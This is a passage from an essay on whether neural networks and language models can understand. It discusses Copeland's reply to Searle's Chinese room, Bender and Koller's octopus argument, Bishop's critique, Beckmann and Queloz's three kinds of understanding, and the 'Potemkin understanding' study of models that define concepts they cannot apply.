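In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), Copeland describes how this might work. The players pass each other coloured tokens, green for connections with positive weights and red for negative ones. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. During training, the players correct their lists as a trainer shouts instructions.

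No player learns Chinese this way, but Copeland objects that the gym as a whole might, because what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. A company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. The original argument has the same gap, since its conclusion about the whole system of man, rules and paper is drawn from what is true of the man in the room.

Searle had tried to close this gap in 1980. He imagined memorising the rules and doing all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him. He still would not understand Chinese, and he concluded that no part of him could either. Copeland replies with a story about researchers who wire up a small area of a kidnapped man's brain to prove theorems in logic. The theorems appear on a screen and mean nothing to the man, yet part of him is proving them.

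Copeland's objection holds even if proving theorems takes less than understanding Chinese, because he needs only one case in which a part can do what the person cannot. Searle then has to explain why understanding should be an exception. Copeland does not claim that the room understands Chinese, and he doubts that Schank's program understood its stories. His objection defeats Searle's proof without settling whether the room understands.

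Copeland also objects that the gym only simulates a network. Searle often warned that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet, so he can hardly argue that a network lacks understanding because its simulation lacks it, any more than he could argue that real stomachs do not digest pizza because simulated ones do not.

### If nobody wrote the rule book

Copeland's point about simulation has less force for today's language models, which normally run as programs on digital computers. A clerk who worked through the weights with a pencil would be doing the same arithmetic as the model, but would not know at the end what the text was about.

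Training changes where the rule book comes from, but none of Searle's premises concern its origin. The clerk could also do the training by hand, calculating gradients and correcting weights, and produce the finished rule book without learning any Chinese. The argument in this form therefore applies to learned programs as much as to written ones, and so does the objection that the whole system might understand.

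A network's training history can affect what its states are about. On Mollo and Millière's account, a state represents rain partly because tracking rain was useful during training. Suppose a random number generator produced an exact copy of a trained network's weights by chance. The copy would give the same answers, but its states would have no such history, so on this account they would not yet represent anything.

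Searle would reject this account. Chalmers quotes him as holding that a brain in a vat could have exactly the thoughts Searle has now, so for Searle the contents that matter depend on what happens inside a system. Mollo and Millière are concerned with content that depends on how a state is connected to things outside it, and a network could have one kind of content without the other.

Learning also weakens one of Searle's explanations. He held that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of its programmers and users. That is plausible for Schank's program, because people wrote down the information about restaurants. It is less plausible for the 1986 family-tree network, which learned to use a neuron for generations without a programmer assigning it. Searle could still say that the meaning is in the minds of the researchers who found that neuron, but he would have to explain why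 the neuron helped the network answer correctly before they looked.

### The octopus on the cable

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller focused more on what anyone can learn from text alone than on whether computers can understand. They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and argued that a learner with access only to the words cannot learn this relation.

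Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

For a while, A notices nothing. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back some praise, and A will take it as a sensible reply. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks A has. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has no similar exchange to copy.

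The bear story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what machines can do. GPT-2 produced nonsense when Bender and Koller gave it A's plea for help, but current chatbots can give reasonable advice. This does not refute the argument, because the internet contains a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Chatbots also learn from people's ratings and often from pictures, and Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on words alone.

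A better reply is that text contains information about the things it describes. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing one run could not learn what the programs do. But programmers often write checks into their code, such as "assert 2 + 3 == 5", and from enough of these a learner could work out what the plus sign does without running anything. Bender and Koller accepted that such checks supply more than form. Ordinary writing arguably contains something similar, since people mostly try to write what they believe.

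In 2021, Will Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith showed mathematically that such checks let a learner work out which expressions mean the same in languages where an expression always has the same value. When an expression's value depends on its context, as that of "x + 1" does, the task can be impossible for any algorithm. Natural languages contain many context-dependent words, such as "here" and "she", so the result supports some of Bender and Koller's pessimism. But it concerns exact success in the worst case, and a learner may do well on most sentences without meeting that standard.

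### Whether a computation can grasp anything

Critics often blame neural networks' mistakes on a lack of causal reasoning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting and argued that machines need to reason about causes. Bishop (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* that this remedy would fail because a computation "cannot understand anything at all."

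Bishop makes one testable claim, that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples because its knowledge is spread across its weights. He also argues that networks place things in a space where distances can be compared, and that this suits numbers better than messy real-world things like bananas and doors, which have no natural order.

The family-tree network's neurons for generation and branch are evidence against the first claim, and so are the circles in which the modular addition network arranged its numbers, because both capture relationships between training examples. The remark about bananas and doors is true but is a weaker objection than Bishop suggests, because points in a plane have distances between them without being in any order, and a network can use hundreds of dimensions.

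Bishop's general claim does not depend on these details. He relies partly on the Chinese room and on an argument about consciousness that he calls "dancing with pixies". Suppose running a certain program produces conscious experience. With a fixed input, the program goes through a fixed series of states. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of states, and anyone could draw up a table that matches the two series step by step. The rock would then be running the program too, and so would nearly everything else. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program does not produce consciousness.

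The usual reply, which Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that the rock matches only one run. A computer would have gone through different states with different input, but the table does not cover what the rock would have done. Bishop has answered that the parts of a program that are idle during a run do not affect that run, so removing them should not remove an experience.

Bishop's answer is somewhat convincing about experience, but much less so about understanding. Someone who answers one question correctly but could not have answered any other has probably memorized the answer. The ability to answer other questions is a large part of what people mean by understanding, and the rock lacks it. So even if the argument about pixies succeeded, it would leave open whether a computation can understand in this sense.

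### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model with conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. One with principled understanding has found a rule behind many facts and no longer needs to store each one.

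Their main example of the first kind is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could also respond this way, so the team checked what produced the highest activations and found only the Golden Gate Bridge.

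When the team held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can change what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because such extreme values never occur in normal use. A better test is to replace one feature with another at ordinary strength, as in the experiment that changed the model's output from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

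The experiments in earlier sections include cases for and against each kind.

| Kind | A case in favour | A case against |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The Golden Gate Bridge feature | A feature for God that also responds to unrelated text |
| State of the world | Othello-GPT's board, which researchers can read and edit | Streets that do not exist in a network's map of Manhattan |
| Principled | Addition modulo 113 by adding angles | Orbits predicted without Newton's law |

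The cases against understanding are as important as the cases for it, because they show that a network can perform well and still fail these tests. An account that credited every successful network with understanding would be of little use.

One model can also succeed and fail at once. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the more advanced mechanisms work alongside simpler ones, such as memorised text and rules of thumb, rather than replacing them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes that go beyond memory but are not a general method. Whether Claude understands addition may therefore depend on which numbers it has to add.

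The ranking of the three kinds is less convincing. Beckmann and Queloz place principled understanding at the top, but the modular addition network reached it though its training covered nothing except 113 symbols. Nothing in that training connected the symbols with quantities or days, and the network's method would work equally well for the days of a calendar that repeats every 113 days. Most people would say that a child who can count sheep but cannot yet add understands more about numbers than the network does.

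Searle would deny that any of these networks understands. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and wrote that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he held that computers understand nothing, just like his car and his adding machine. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a system's internal states are organised, but Searle held that no formal organisation is enough for understanding, so finding more of it would not have changed his mind.

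### Correct definitions and wrong uses

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked about the word, the model correctly answered that it did not rhyme.

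Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who correctly answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept can usually answer the rest. If models go wrong in ways that people do not, the same questions reveal much less about them.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure score was 55% for deciding whether something was an example, and 40% each for producing and editing examples. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so for the first task the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing count as 100%. A score of 55% therefore means the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

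The models still made many mistakes about concepts they had just defined. The researchers also asked models to produce examples and then, in a separate question, to judge them. The models often disagreed with their earlier answers. Strict grading cannot explain these disagreements, because each model judged its own examples.

It is less clear that the models lack the concepts, because some of the tasks also need other skills. Rhyme depends on sound and a haiku on counting syllables, but a language model receives only tokens. A person can know what a perfect fifth is in music and fail to recognise one by ear. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than the argument about exams suggests. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may score differently.

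The results fit Beckmann and Queloz's account fairly well. If a model has several mechanisms for the same subject, one may produce the definition while another chooses the rhyming word. Researchers could test this by looking for an internal state that is active in both tasks and then changing it. If both answers changed, the model would be using one concept and perhaps applying it badly. If only the definition changed, the definition would be closer to a memorised text.

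### Understanding, consciousness and the meaning of the word

Part of the disagreement comes from how closely people connect understanding with consciousness. According to Chalmers, Searle came to hold that a mental state has real content only if it is conscious or could become so. On that view, a network that could never be conscious understands nothing, however well it is organised. Beckmann and Queloz do not require experience, so a network could have all three of their kinds of understanding without feeling anything. Finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model is not evidence that the model experiences the bridge.

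Evidence can settle several of the narrower disputes. Researchers can check whether a model uses the same internal state to define a concept and to apply it. They could also test the octopus argument more fairly by training a model on text alone, with everything about some activity removed, and then asking the model for help with that activity. Success would count against Bender and Koller's prediction, but not against their definition of meaning, which implies that a learner of form alone has not learned what the words are about.

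Other disputes are about how to use the word "understanding". Two people may agree that a model uses many narrow rules to multiply short numbers and fails on long ones, and disagree only about whether to call this a partial understanding of multiplication. They can settle this by choosing a definition, but their choice will not affect how well the model multiplies.

Searle and the Churchlands disagreed about what formal processes can produce. Their dispute was not just about words, but no test of a program's behaviour could decide it. Knowing more about a network's mechanisms would not decide it either, because Searle granted from the start that the program in the room could be any program.
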